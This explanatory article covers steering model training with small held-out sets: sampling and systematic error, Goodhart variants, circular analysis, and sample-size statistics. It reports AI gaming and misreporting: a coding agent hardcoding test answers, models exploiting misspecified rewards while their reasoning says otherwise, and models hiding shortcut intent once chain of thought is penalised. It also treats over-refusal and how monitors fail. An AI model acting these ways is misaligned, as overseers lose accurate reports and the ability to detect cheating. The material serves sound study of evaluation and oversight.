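# Steering Training with a Small Held-Out Set: Measurement Error and Goodhart Failures

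## What the controller does and what its readings contain

A training controller is a procedure that uses a measurement of a machine-learning model to adjust the model's training. The measurement is usually a test score, which is the average grade of the model's outputs on a set of items. The controller can adjust anything that affects the next stretch of training, such as the weight on a penalty or the mix of data. Developers have long made such adjustments by hand, but automatic rules and AI agents that edit training code now make them too. When the adjustment is automated, an error in the score can affect the model before anyone has looked at the score.

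Training optimises the model's weights using only the *training set*. The controller takes its score from the *feedback set*, held-out data that the model never trains on. A score on the training set would be circular evidence, because training has already fitted the model to those items. Feedback sets are often small because people have to write and check the items.

### The loop

Write uₜ for the setting in round t. One round runs as follows:

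1. Train the model on the training set with setting uₜ. Call the resulting model θₜ.
2. Run θₜ on the n items of the feedback set and grade the outputs. The average grade is the reading, yₜ.
3. Compute the next setting, uₜ₊₁, from yₜ and often from earlier readings as well.
4. Return to step 1 with the new setting, either continuing the same training run or starting a fresh one.

A controller for image classifiers has all these parts. Christensen, Bench and colleagues (2026), in *Ctrl-A*, distort the training images (by rotating them or changing the contrast, for example) so that the classifier does not simply memorise them. Their controller sets the strength of the distortions. After each phase of training it takes the loss, the error that training minimises, on the distorted training images and divides it by the loss on held-out images. It then compares this ratio, κₜ, with a chosen value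 κ*:

ξₜ₊₁ = ξₜ + K(κₜ − κ*)

Here ξ runs from 0 to 1, with values near 1 meaning weak distortion, and K, the *gain*, sets how far the setting moves for a given discrepancy. The controller weakens the distortions when the ratio is above κ* and strengthens them when it is below, since a low ratio suggests memorisation. The held-out images therefore steer the training, even though no weights are fitted to them.

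Other controllers differ mainly in how much they may change. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues adjusted a penalty weight by at most 2% per step, raising it when the model had drifted too far from its original version and lowering it when the model had not drifted far enough. Practice has since returned to a small fixed weight or none, according to Lambert's *Lecture 10*, though *Pixelis* (2026) still adjusts this penalty by feedback. A data-mixture policy changes the proportions of the training data. The online version of *RegMix-D* (2026) does this during the run by feeding the losses observed so far into a regression model fitted on earlier trial runs. A hyperparameter search compares whole configurations. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) scored 15 combinations of safety data and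 over-refusal data on a validation set and chose 1,200 examples of each.

AI agents can change more of the training process than other controllers can. *Beneath the Diff* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies loops in which a language model proposes a patch to the training code, runs the patched code and typically keeps the patch if a metric improves by more than a noise threshold. In these loops, the setting uₜ is the entire training program. In *AI Training Manager* (Rao and Advani, 2026), the language model can only adjust controls such as the learning rate, within fixed bounds, and cannot edit the code or the weights.

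### A running example: refusing harmful requests

Consider a developer who wants a chat model to refuse harmful requests. The training data mix ordinary instructions with refusal examples, each of which pairs a harmful request with a refusal. The setting uₜ is the share of refusal examples in the mix. The feedback set holds 200 harmful prompts, and yₜ is the fraction of them that the model refuses. The controller aims at 95%, or 190 prompts out of 200, by the rule

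uₜ₊₁ = uₜ + K(0.95 − yₜ)

With K = 0.2 and a reading of 180 refusals (0.90), the share rises by one percentage point, say from 5% to 6%.

The rule assumes that more refusal examples produce more refusals, which is often true. *DataRx* (2026) reports that adding one safety example per hundred ordinary ones, drawn at random from the Aegis dataset, cut a Llama 3 model's rate of unsafe answers to harmful prompts from 20% to 7.5%. The same proportion from another dataset, BeaverTails, raised the rate to 59%, and in a test on mathematics fine-tuning, larger shares of BeaverTails made safety worse. A controller using BeaverTails would respond to each low reading by adding more of the data that had caused it.

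The developer's goal, or *target*, is harder to define than the score the controller reads. That score is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for the target, and here it is the refusal rate on harmful prompts alone. A model that refused everything would score 100% and be useless. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) illustrates the problem with two questions, one about how to blow up a house and one about how to blow up a balloon. The target can be defined as the probability that the model both refuses a harmful request, drawn at random from those that real users will send, and answers a harmless one in similar words.

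### Three parts of a reading

Let Gₜ be the value of the target for the model θₜ. Let Mₜ be the proxy's expected score: the refusal rate that the same model would show on an unlimited supply of prompts like the 200, graded in the same way. Then

yₜ = Gₜ + (Mₜ − Gₜ) + (yₜ − Mₜ)

or, in words, reading = target + systematic error + sampling error. The equation is true by definition. If the reading is 0.95, the expected score 0.93 and the target 0.70, the systematic error is 0.23 and the sampling error 0.02. The controller receives only the 0.95.

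Sampling error arises because a different sample of 200 prompts would have given a somewhat different count. It shrinks as the number of prompts grows, and at a refusal rate of 95% on 200 prompts it is typically about 1.5 percentage points. It averages out to zero as long as the model does not depend on the particular prompts in the set. Each round of control weakens this condition slightly, because the setting carries information about those prompts into the training.

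Adding more items of the same kind does not reduce systematic error. In the example, most of it arises because the feedback set contains no harmless look-alikes. The prompts may also differ from what users type, and the grader may make consistent mistakes. According to *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026), the wording of the test prompt, the method of generating the answer and the rule for parsing it also affect a benchmark score independently of the model's ability.

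More data can even make scores look more reliable than they are. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, studied tests graded by a language model. Changing the judge model or its instructions changes the scores, but the usual formula for the margin of error ignores this. On data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between models' answers, the resulting 95% confidence intervals contained the right value less often as the number of items grew, because they narrowed around scores that the choice of judge had already shifted.

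Developers could correct for a constant systematic error if they knew its size. If the score ran five points high, they could aim five points higher. But Gₜ and Mₜ both depend on the current model, which the controller keeps changing. Kim and Kim fine-tuned the same Llama model on two versions of the same refusals, one that opened with a stock apology and one that kept only the explanation. Both models complied with between 2% and 6% of the prompts on two harmful sets, so a feedback set of harmful prompts would barely distinguish them. Yet on the XSTest-Safe test set, which contains harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, the first model answered 39% and the second answered 71%. If users' own look-alikes resembled these, the target could be no higher than 0.39 for the first model and 0.71 for the second.

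Chance affects training as well as the test. Ziegler and colleagues adopted their controller because runs with the same penalty weight but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the original model. This variation changes Gₜ and Mₜ themselves, so using a larger feedback set measures it more precisely but does not reduce it.

### Goodhart's law on the running example

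In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote, about British monetary policy, that a pattern found in past statistics tends to break down once people use it to control the outcome. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the familiar version, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure (*Why machines will still not rule the world*, 2026). Her "target" is the number people aim at, which is the proxy here. For a training controller, a *Goodhart failure* occurs when optimising the proxy raises it without a matching gain in the target, or with a loss. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms, which often occur together.

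The *regressional* variant requires only an inexact score. Manheim and Garrabrant model the proxy as the goal plus normally distributed noise. A very high score then tends to combine a high value with lucky noise, so the value is predictably lower than the score. Suppose the controller tries twenty shares of refusal examples and keeps the model with the highest reading. Some of those models will have refused a few extra prompts only because of which 200 prompts were in the set. If the models' expected scores are normally distributed with a spread of 1.5 points, about as large as the sampling error, then on average half of any model's lead over the mean is luck, so the top model's score is too high, although that model is still the best choice.

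*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reviews results in which, if the error has heavier tails than the goal (very large errors are relatively common), selecting more strictly on the proxy can stop helping and may even lower the goal. Counting refusals among 200 prompts rarely produces such errors, but a grader completely fooled by one style of answer might.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a response to Garrabrant's earlier version of the list, objects that the regressional variant seems remote from what Goodhart's law originally described, and that a definition wide enough to include it is very wide. This is a fair objection historically. But a developer looking at a score of 95% still has reason to keep the mechanisms on one list, because they all leave the score too high, and to distinguish between them, because their remedies differ.

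In the *extremal* variant, the proxy tracks the target over the ordinary range but not at the extremes. For example, between 2% and 10% refusal examples, a model that refuses more harmful prompts may also be better at recognising harm. At 40% it may refuse nearly everything, so that the proxy approaches 1 while the target approaches 0. *Better Call Reward* (2026) documents a failure of this kind, in which training pushed a legal reasoning model's answers to their length limit. Over the second half of the run, the proxy reward averaged 1.02 while the true reward averaged 0.03. Aiming for 95% instead of the maximum gives some protection, since the controller stops adding refusal examples once the model reaches that score. This fails if the goal is too high for the feedback set. If 20 of the 200 prompts are harmless but mislabelled as harmful, a model with perfect judgement scores 90%, and the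 controller will keep adding refusal examples until the model refuses things it should answer.

The *causal* variant depends on how the score rises, and it can appear at moderate readings. Across models that nobody has tuned for refusal, the refusal rate and good judgement may go together because both depend on understanding the request. Adding refusal examples can raise the refusal rate without that understanding. Kim and Kim found that stock refusal phrases make a model rely on alarming words in the prompt, which are common in harmful prompts, so the reading improves. Just moving the phrase from the start of each training refusal to the end raised the Llama model's answer rate on XSTest-Safe to 60%. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) instead changed the harmless training examples. With 248 built around the trigger expressions, the model wrongly refused far less often than it did with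 about 22,000 generic instructions.

The *adversarial* variant requires a second actor whose aims differ from the developer's. This could be an AI agent that replaces the arithmetic rule, edits the training code and keeps any edit that raises the reading. If the agent can open the file with the 200 prompts, one very easy edit is to copy them into the refusal examples. The reading then goes to 100%, but requests unlike those 200 may get the same answers as before.

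Something close to this happened in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues, 2026), which had two coding agents write software to identify Quranic verses in noisy speech transcripts. In each of its three runs, OpenAI's Codex hardcoded between 19 and 41 verse numbers, mostly memorised answers to individual test rows. Its error score was about a tenth of that of Claude Code, which hardcoded none. The agents had been getting failure reports that included the expected answers. In a second study, the researchers withheld those answers, added a held-out test set, told the agents about it, and isolated the runs from one another. The memorisation disappeared, but because the researchers made these changes together, it is unclear which was responsible. Whether or not Codex intended to memorise answers, a search for higher scores will find memorisation if it is available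 and easy.

### What a small sample adds

A small feedback set mainly worsens the regressional variant of Goodhart's law. Going from 200 prompts to 20,000 would cut the sampling error to a tenth, and would reduce the luck in the winning score by the same factor. It would not help with a model that refuses everything or one that reacts to alarming words. Set size also matters somewhat for the adversarial variant, because 200 answers are easier to memorise than 20,000.

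Noise from a small sample can also hide the onset of the other variants. In the loops that He and colleagues ran, the gains on the agent's own metric overstated the gains on independent held-out tests by a factor of 2.0 to 2.6 by iteration 300. A gap that wide is easy to see, but it is much harder to see early on. Suppose that over-refusal widens the gap between the feedback score and a second score that follows the target properly by half a percentage point per round. If each score rests on 200 items and has the sampling error given above, the difference between them fluctuates by about 2.2 points from sampling alone. The gap takes about nine rounds to reach twice that size, and by then the controller has changed the training data nine times.

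The same noise also changes the share of refusal examples. A model whose expected refusal rate is exactly 95% will produce a reading of 93% or less roughly one time in eight, and the controller then adds refusal examples that the model did not need. When a later reading is high by chance, the controller removes some. The share therefore fluctuates, and on some rounds it may reach the range where the model begins to refuse harmless questions.

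## Which data the controller may optimise on and which may only check it

The errors described so far occur even when the 200 prompts are fully separate from the training data. Without that separation, a score can also show an improvement that does not exist. Evidence is *circular* when a developer offers a score as proof of success but the same data helped produce that success. This obviously happens when the developer fits the model's weights to the data, but it also happens when the data influenced which model, test items or grading rule the developer kept.

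### Double dipping

Neuroscientists call this mistake *double dipping*. A brain scan measures activity at around 100,000 points, called voxels. Researchers often select the voxels that respond to whatever they are studying, then analyse those voxels in detail. In 2009, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues showed in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* what can happen when the selection and the analysis use the same data.

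Their data came from people who looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether the object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers wanted to tell, from activity in one brain region, which kind of object a person was seeing and which judgement they were making. They first used all the scanning runs to select every voxel whose activity differed significantly between any two conditions. Then they trained a classifier on the odd-numbered runs and tested it on the even-numbered ones. It identified both the object category and the judgement more than 90% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But it did equally well when they replaced the brain data with random numbers.

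The classifier never trained on the test runs, but the researchers had used those runs to select the voxels. This selection kept voxels whose noise happened to agree between the odd and even runs. When the researchers chose voxels without using the test runs, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real data, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, while accuracy for the object category fell to about 75% and remained significant. The circular analysis had given no way to tell that only the object-category finding was real.

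A developer can make the same mistake with prompts. Suppose she collects 1,000 harmful prompts, runs an old and a new model on all of them, and discards many of the prompts on which the new model did worse because she considers them badly worded. Dividing the remaining prompts at random into two held-out sets does not help, because the new model will look better on both. She has to divide the prompts before anyone looks at the results.

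Strict statistics at the selection stage do not solve the problem either. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that responded equally to conditions A and B but not to condition D, and located it with a properly corrected test of A against D. When they then compared A with B in the located region on the same data, they found a stronger response to A in 20 of 100 simulations, compared with about five for a valid test. They also checked 134 brain-imaging papers from 2008 and found at least one circular analysis in 57 of them, though they did not conclude that the papers' main claims were wrong.

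### What a separate feedback set guarantees

Write g(θ, x) = 1 if model θ refuses prompt x, and 0 if it does not. Suppose the developer draws the prompts x₁, …, xₙ at random from a large pool and makes no use of them in training. The reading is

y = (1/n) Σ g(θ, xᵢ)

and the proxy's expected score, M(θ), is the average of g(θ, x) over the whole pool. For a model that is already fixed, each term g(θ, xᵢ) has the expected value M(θ), because xᵢ is just a random prompt from the pool. The average of n such terms has the same expected value:

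E[y | θ] = M(θ)

The reading is therefore *unbiased*. It can miss in either direction but does not tend to be too high or too low, however badly the model has overfitted its training set. This is only true for prompts like those in the pool, though, and any systematic error between M and the target remains.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) point out in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that this argument requires the model to be independent of the held-out data. They note that in practice people usually reuse such data to tune hyperparameters, select features and decide when to stop training, and any of these can break the independence. A single step of the refusal controller can break it too. The first model, θ₁, does not depend on the 200 prompts. But the controller computes the second setting, u₂, from the reading y₁, which depends on those prompts. θ₂ therefore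 depends on them too, and E[y₂ | θ₂] may no longer equal M(θ₂).

How much this matters depends on how the controller uses its readings. Suppose the 200 prompts happen to be slightly easy, so every model scores two points higher on them than on the whole pool. The controller adjusts the share of refusal examples until the reading is 95%, which leaves the model's expected refusal rate at 93%. If the prompts were two points too hard, the same reading would leave the expected rate at 97%. Easy and hard sets are about equally likely, so the controller's final reading is not too high on average. But further readings cannot reveal the error, because every round uses the same prompts.

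The errors no longer cancel if the controller selects for high readings. Suppose it ends the run at the first reading of 95% or more. A model with an expected rate of 93% scores that high on about one in six random sets of 200 prompts. The run then ends with a reading at least two points too high, but a reading that is too low only leads to another round. Keeping the best of many candidates also biases the score upward.

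### Four roles for the data

The training set cannot show whether the model has really improved, and the feedback set's guarantee holds only until the controller first acts on it. To check later gains, the developer needs an *audit set*, which is held-out data that the controller does not read. But a developer who finds a problem in an audit will stop or change the run, so the audit set also gradually influences the model. A final claim about the model therefore needs a *blind set*, which is held-out data that has had no influence on the run.

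| Data | Who reads it | How often | What the reader gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | The training algorithm, and anyone diagnosing failures | Continuously | Every item and its answer |
| Feedback set | The controller, through a separate scoring program | Once per round | One average score |
| Audit set | A reviewer outside the loop | At a few points fixed in advance | Preferably yes or no: does the gain appear here too? |
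| Blind set | Nobody until all training decisions are final, then the reviewer | Once | Full results |

Coarse results from a held-out set limit how much information about its items can enter training. Dwork and colleagues show that if all the earlier results fit in k bits, a developer could have reacted to at most 2ᵏ different histories of results, and the bound on the risk of a misleading result grows by at most that factor. Five yes-or-no audits allow 32 histories, while five exact scores on 200 items allow more than 300 billion.

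A set's role depends on how people use it. If a developer compares three versions of the grading instructions by their scores on the audit set and keeps the one that gives the best score, she has used the audit set as a feedback set. A blind set also becomes a feedback set if a disappointing score on it leads her to train the model for another month. The retrained model then needs a new blind set.

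### How held-out items leak into training

Near-duplicates can undo the separation even when no item appears in two files. Suppose the training set contains a refusal to explain how to pick a neighbour's lock, and the feedback set contains a reworded version of the same request. If the model refuses it, the score counts this as evidence of general caution, though the model may have learned only one answer. A search for identical text will miss such pairs, so the developer also has to compare prompts by meaning. In the running example, she has to repeat this comparison every round because the controller keeps adding refusal examples.

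All items from the same template, author or source document should go into the same set. Suppose someone wrote the 200 prompts by filling in 20 templates ten times each. If other versions of those templates are in the training set, a high score may show only that the model recognises the templates. And if the model treats all versions of a template alike, the set contains only 20 independent tests. Treating related observations as independent is called pseudoreplication. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, found it in 12% of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected it in another 36%.

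Even that may not be enough if one process generates all the items. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the AI safety group Redwood Research gives the example of honeypots, which are tests that tempt a model to misbehave. (CoT, or chain of thought, is the reasoning a model writes before its answer.) If developers generate honeypots and training examples by the same method, and both look unlike real use, training may teach the model to recognise when it is being tested. Some of the audit items should come from another source, ideally real users.

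Item-level results reveal much more about the held-out set than an average does. An average over 200 prompts has 201 possible values, while a list of passes and failures has 2²⁰⁰. An AI agent that receives the 20 prompts on which the model failed can write training examples for those 20, and the next measured pass rate may be close to 100% even if the model has changed little on other requests. The coding agent that memorised Quranic test rows had received failure reports of this kind, with the correct answers included. People who write training data after reading the failures can do the same thing more slowly. Failures are still the best guide to what is going wrong, so it makes sense to set aside a batch of prompts whose failures can be read, and to count that batch as training data from then on.

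Lists of failures can also lead to circular comparisons. Suppose the next model refuses eight of the 20 prompts that the previous one answered. If responses vary between attempts, some of those eight would have changed without any training, and some of the 180 prompts refused earlier will now be answered. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes the equivalent error in neuroscience, where researchers sort neurons by initial activity and then find that the least active ones have become more active.

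Two sets with no items in common can still share errors if the same judge scores both. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) trains models to disclose, in their written reasoning, when an insertion in the prompt has influenced their answer. One frozen language model judges, in separate calls, whether the answer shows the influence and whether the reasoning attributes it to the insertion, and these two judgements determine the reward. The call that checks the answer does not include the reasoning, which partly separates the judgements, but any weakness of the judge can affect both. If a developer then used the same judge in the audit, new prompts would not help much, because a style of answer that earned reward by fooling the judge in training would score well again. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) notes that rewarding a monitor's judgements can produce improvements specific to that monitor.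 An audit should use a different judge, and people should grade at least a sample of the answers.

Some leaks are software errors. Redwood Research reports that a mistake at Anthropic exposed the chain of thought to the reward function in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same mistake had affected two earlier models without anyone noticing. Redwood thinks that inspecting 100 random inputs to the reward function would probably have caught it. At a rate of 8%, the chance of finding at least one case among 100 is over 99.9%. An earlier error affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, so the same inspection would have had at most a 1% chance of finding it. For errors this rare, Redwood suggests an automatic test that changes only the reasoning and checks whether the reward changes. A developer can test an audit set similarly by replacing its items and repeating a short run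 with the same random seed. The resulting model should be the same, apart from small numerical differences.

### Measures to train on and measures to reserve

Holding back items guards against memorisation, but not against a model learning to satisfy the measure without meeting the target, because such a model also does well on new items. To detect this, the developer has to hold back a whole *measure*, meaning a different way of examining the model that no reward, penalty or controller uses. The model's chain of thought is a much-debated candidate.

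*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) gives the main reason for reserving the chain of thought for checking. Training usually rewards the final answer and shapes the reasoning only indirectly, so the reasoning may still reveal things the model has learned to keep out of its answers, such as an intention to cheat. Long, in *can reasoning models avoid the most forbidden technique*, quotes the blogger Zvi's strict rule that developers should train only on outputs and never on the technique used to inspect how the model produced them, since that would teach the model to defeat the technique. Experiments in OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring*, from March 2025, support the rule only in part. Adding a reasoning monitor to the reward made agents more capable and better behaved under light optimisation, but under heavy optimisation they kept cheating and hid their intent.

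*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how this happened by accident at Google. A penalty for taking shortcuts (earning reward without doing the task properly) also applied to a model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). They concern a small training run that was not part of any production model. Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by the frequency of hacking-related terms, fell by 61%, but solution features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

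If the shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of silent ones roughly quadrupled. A developer who relied on the reasoning alone would have recorded a large improvement in a run where cheating was probably increasing. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer took the reasoning as input, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline, though it comes from only one small pair of runs. Zvi's *Gemini 4 Argon* quotes the report on Google's policy, which is to avoid training against its monitors or using their outputs as a training signal.

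Exposing a check to training does not always do visible damage. OpenAI reported in May 2026 that it had accidentally graded the chain of thought in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, it discovered this by building an automatic detection system and scanning earlier runs. OpenAI found no clear loss of *monitorability* (how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from the reasoning), but it kept its policy of not grading reasoning because it expects enough pressure would cause harm. This fits the contrast between light and heavy optimisation in *CoT Monitoring*. As that paper also notes, it is difficult to tell when reasoning has become misleading, so a developer may not know when she has moved from light to heavy optimisation.

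A measure can stop being informative even if nobody trains on it. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained three models on rewards that contradicted their instructions. In one task, the prompt set a word limit, but training rewarded answers that exceeded it. The reward never depended on the reasoning. The models learned to exceed the limit, sometimes threefold, while their reasoning was mainly about how to stay within it. Across this task and two others, a monitor that read the reasoning flagged only 18% of the cases in which the models exploited the reward.

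This is an argument for training on the measure, or at least for training the model to keep it informative. Yan and Hewitt had a language model infer what the reward favoured from sample answers and their scores, and included its description in the prompt for half of the training attempts. The monitor then flagged 85% of the cases. The models still exploited the reward 79% of the time, compared with 87% before, so the method made the reasoning more informative but did little to change the behaviour. The method also produced false alarms on correctly trained models. *Monitorability Is Trainable* uses a different signal, the mutual information between reasoning and answer, which is high when the reasoning narrows down the answer. The training doesn't use any monitor's verdict, so the monitor can still serve as a separate check.

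Training on a test is worthwhile only if it raises the share of sound models at least as much as screening with the test would. Suppose half of all training runs produce a sound model, and a reserved test passes 90% of sound models and 30% of unsound ones. Then 75% of the models that pass are sound. Now suppose the developer instead trains on the test, and nearly every model passes, so passing no longer distinguishes sound models from unsound ones. She is better off if this training raises the share of sound models from 50% to 80%, and worse off if it raises the share only to 60%. The reserved test multiplies the odds that a model is sound by three (0.9/0.3), so training on it must multiply them by at least as much.

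If the developer reserves the test for checking, it rejects 40% of the runs in this example, which is expensive when the runs are large. She must also repeat a rejected run without adjusting the training to pass the test, or the test becomes feedback. If she trains on the test instead, she can no longer use it to find out whether 80% or 60% of the models are sound, so she needs another measure that she has kept out of training.

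For the refusal model, the answer rate on harmless look-alikes is a good measure to train on, because the requirement is easy to state and people can write new items for it. The chain of thought is better kept for checking, since it may reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. The developer should also keep the monitor's alarm rate out of the controller's formula, even if that rate is never part of the reward. Redwood Research warns that selecting against the cheating developers observe may favour models that cheat in ways developers are less likely to notice.

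## How many held-out items the controller needs

Keeping the 200 prompts out of training removes the circularity, but the reading can still miss the model's expected refusal rate by several points. The size of a typical miss is the *standard error*. Each graded answer is 1 or 0 and has variance p(1 − p), where p is the expected refusal rate. The average of n independent answers has a variance n times smaller, so

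SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends printing this figure beside every score, along with the number of questions. About 95% of readings fall within 1.96 standard errors of the expected score, which gives the usual 95% interval. For a model that refuses 95% of harmful prompts:

| Prompts | Standard error (points) | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.1 | ± 6.0 |
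| 200 | 1.5 | ± 3.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.7 | ± 1.4 |
| 1,825 | 0.5 | ± 1.0 |

Halving the error takes four times as many prompts, and an interval of plus or minus one point takes about 1,800. Rates nearer 50% need more. One of Kim and Kim's models answered 71% of harmless look-alikes, and estimating that rate with the same precision takes about 7,900 prompts.

### When the usual interval fails

The interval assumes that readings follow a normal distribution, which is a poor approximation for small sets and for rates near 0% or 100%. If the model refuses all 50 prompts, the formula gives a standard error of zero, so the interval has no width. A model with a true refusal rate of 95% refuses all 50 about one time in 13. Mostly for that reason, the nominal 95% interval for such a model contains the true rate only about 92% of the time.

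Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found the same weakness in simulations where the true accuracy could be anywhere between 0 and 1. (CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal approximation.) With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which are computed by resampling the observed answers, also did badly.

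They recommend replacing the normal formula with either a Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval. The Wilson interval contains every true rate at which the observed score would be unsurprising, using the standard error at that rate instead of at the observed one. The Bayesian interval assumes that, before any data, all rates are equally likely. After s refusals in n prompts, the rate has a Beta(1 + s, 1 + n − s) distribution, and the interval runs from its 2.5th to its 97.5th percentile. For 50 refusals out of 50, the Wilson interval is 93% to 100%. For 190 out of 200, it is 91.0% to 97.3%, while the normal formula gives 92.0% to 98.0%.

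Miller considers the normal formula adequate when there are many questions. Bowyer and colleagues agree for sets of thousands, but see no fixed size above which the formula becomes safe. The Wilson interval also takes only a single call in standard software, so it makes sense to use it by default.

### Comparing two checkpoints on the same prompts

A controller often has to decide whether a new checkpoint (a saved version of the model) is better than the previous one. If both answer the same 200 prompts, the developer can compare them prompt by prompt. Suppose the old checkpoint refuses 186 and the new one refuses 190, a gain of two percentage points. They differ on 10 prompts. The new checkpoint refuses seven that the old one answered, and answers three that the old one refused.

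*Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) points out that prompts on which the two checkpoints agree don't show which is better. McNemar's test therefore uses only the 10 disagreements. If the checkpoints were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favor either one. A split of 7 to 3 or more uneven would then happen about 34% of the time, so the data don't distinguish this gain from chance. A 9 to 1 split would be significant at the usual 5% level, because a split at least that uneven would happen only 2% of the time.

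A two-point gain on 200 prompts cannot meet that standard. In the best case, the checkpoints disagree on only four prompts and the new one wins all four, but four fair coin tosses all land the same way one time in eight. The smallest gain that can pass is three points, which requires six disagreements, all in the new checkpoint's favour.

Pairing still makes the comparison more precise. The standard error of the difference in the example is 1.6 points, against 2.4 if the two checkpoints had answered separate sets of 200. For an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of δ, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the developer needs roughly

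n ≈ 7.85 d/δ²

prompts, where d is the share on which the checkpoints disagree and 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², from the normal distribution. With d = 5%, detecting two points takes about 980 prompts, and 200 prompts can reliably detect only 4.4 points. Miller's example has a larger variance, equivalent to d = 11%, and needs 969 questions to detect three points. Neighbouring checkpoints in one training run usually disagree less than separately trained models, so small gains between them are easier to detect.

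Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, applied this kind of calculation to 40 comparisons among five open models. Seven comparisons had a gap of two points or less, and in all seven the benchmark had too few questions to detect a gap of that size 80% of the time. One gap was 0.46 points on 10,042 questions. An approximate McNemar test gave a p-value of 0.049 for it, and the exact coin-toss version gave 0.054. The exact version is safer when disagreements are few, though it misses slightly more real gains.

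Ignoring the pairing would have raised the required number of questions by a median factor of 2.15. Kotawala attributes the unpaired formula to Miller, but Miller's own sample-size formula is for paired data. Kotawala also points out that it is easy to underestimate the number of questions when adjusting for pairing. Several standard calculators return a sample size for unpaired data, and multiplying it by 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the two models' scores, gives too small a number. In Kotawala's worked example, the result is 515 questions instead of the required 1,028.

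### Failures too rare to appear

Suppose the model refuses all 200 prompts. If its true failure rate is f, the chance of this result is (1 − f)²⁰⁰, which is 5% when f is about 1.5%. The result is therefore compatible with a model that answers one harmful request in 67. In general, if a model has no failures on n prompts, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, an approximation known as the rule of three.

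*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this to existing safety tests. If a model has no failures on the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used set, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57%. A test needs 299 prompts to have less than a 5% chance of missing a failure rate of 1%, and about 3,000 for a rate of 0.1%. A model that fails once in a thousand prompts would get a clean result on AdvBench 59% of the time.

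Steering on such failures is harder still. Kaur calculates that detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% takes about 4,670 prompts per model when the prompts are not paired. At a rate of 0.1%, a set of 200 prompts shows no failures in 82% of rounds, so the controller gets almost no signal. Kaur argues that the efficient remedy is a test that separates safe from unsafe models more sharply, such as a skilled attack that usually works on unsafe models and rarely on acceptable ones. Harder prompts would help the controller in the same way, but they change the proxy, since the failure rate on them no longer estimates the rate on users' requests.

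### Related prompts

These formulas all assume independent prompts. If prompts come in groups of m, and scores within a group have correlation ρ, the variance of the average is multiplied by the *design effect*, 1 + (m − 1)ρ. The 200 prompts from 20 templates in the earlier example therefore give as precise an average as somewhere between 20 independent prompts (ρ = 1) and 200 (ρ = 0).

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems generated from templates. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when all came from ten templates. The correlation within templates was about 0.74. If the refusal prompts were as closely related, the 200 prompts from 20 templates would give only as much precision as about 26 independent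 ones, and the standard error would be 4.3 points instead of 1.5. Writing more versions of each template would hardly help, because at this correlation going from five to ten lowers the standard deviation by only about 2%. Other groupings matter much less. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software tasks, the correlation within a code repository was around 0.04.

Miller's *clustered standard error* adds the correlations within groups to the usual formula, and on one reading-comprehension test it was three times the simple standard error. But this correction, like a bootstrap that resamples whole groups, has to estimate the variation between groups from the groups in the set. In Qiu's experiments, 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates, and never with a single repository. Qiu instead estimates ρ from other data, preferably from at least 15 sources,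 and notes that an automated pipeline can use the runs it has already done.

For a paired comparison, the relevant ρ is the correlation of the *differences* between the two models, which can be large when one model's advantage is confined to a few topics. Kotawala found a 6.6-point gap between models on a 12,032-question benchmark. Detecting that gap seemed to require only 432 questions, but correcting for the grouping of questions by subject raised the requirement to 13,621.

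### Several answers per prompt

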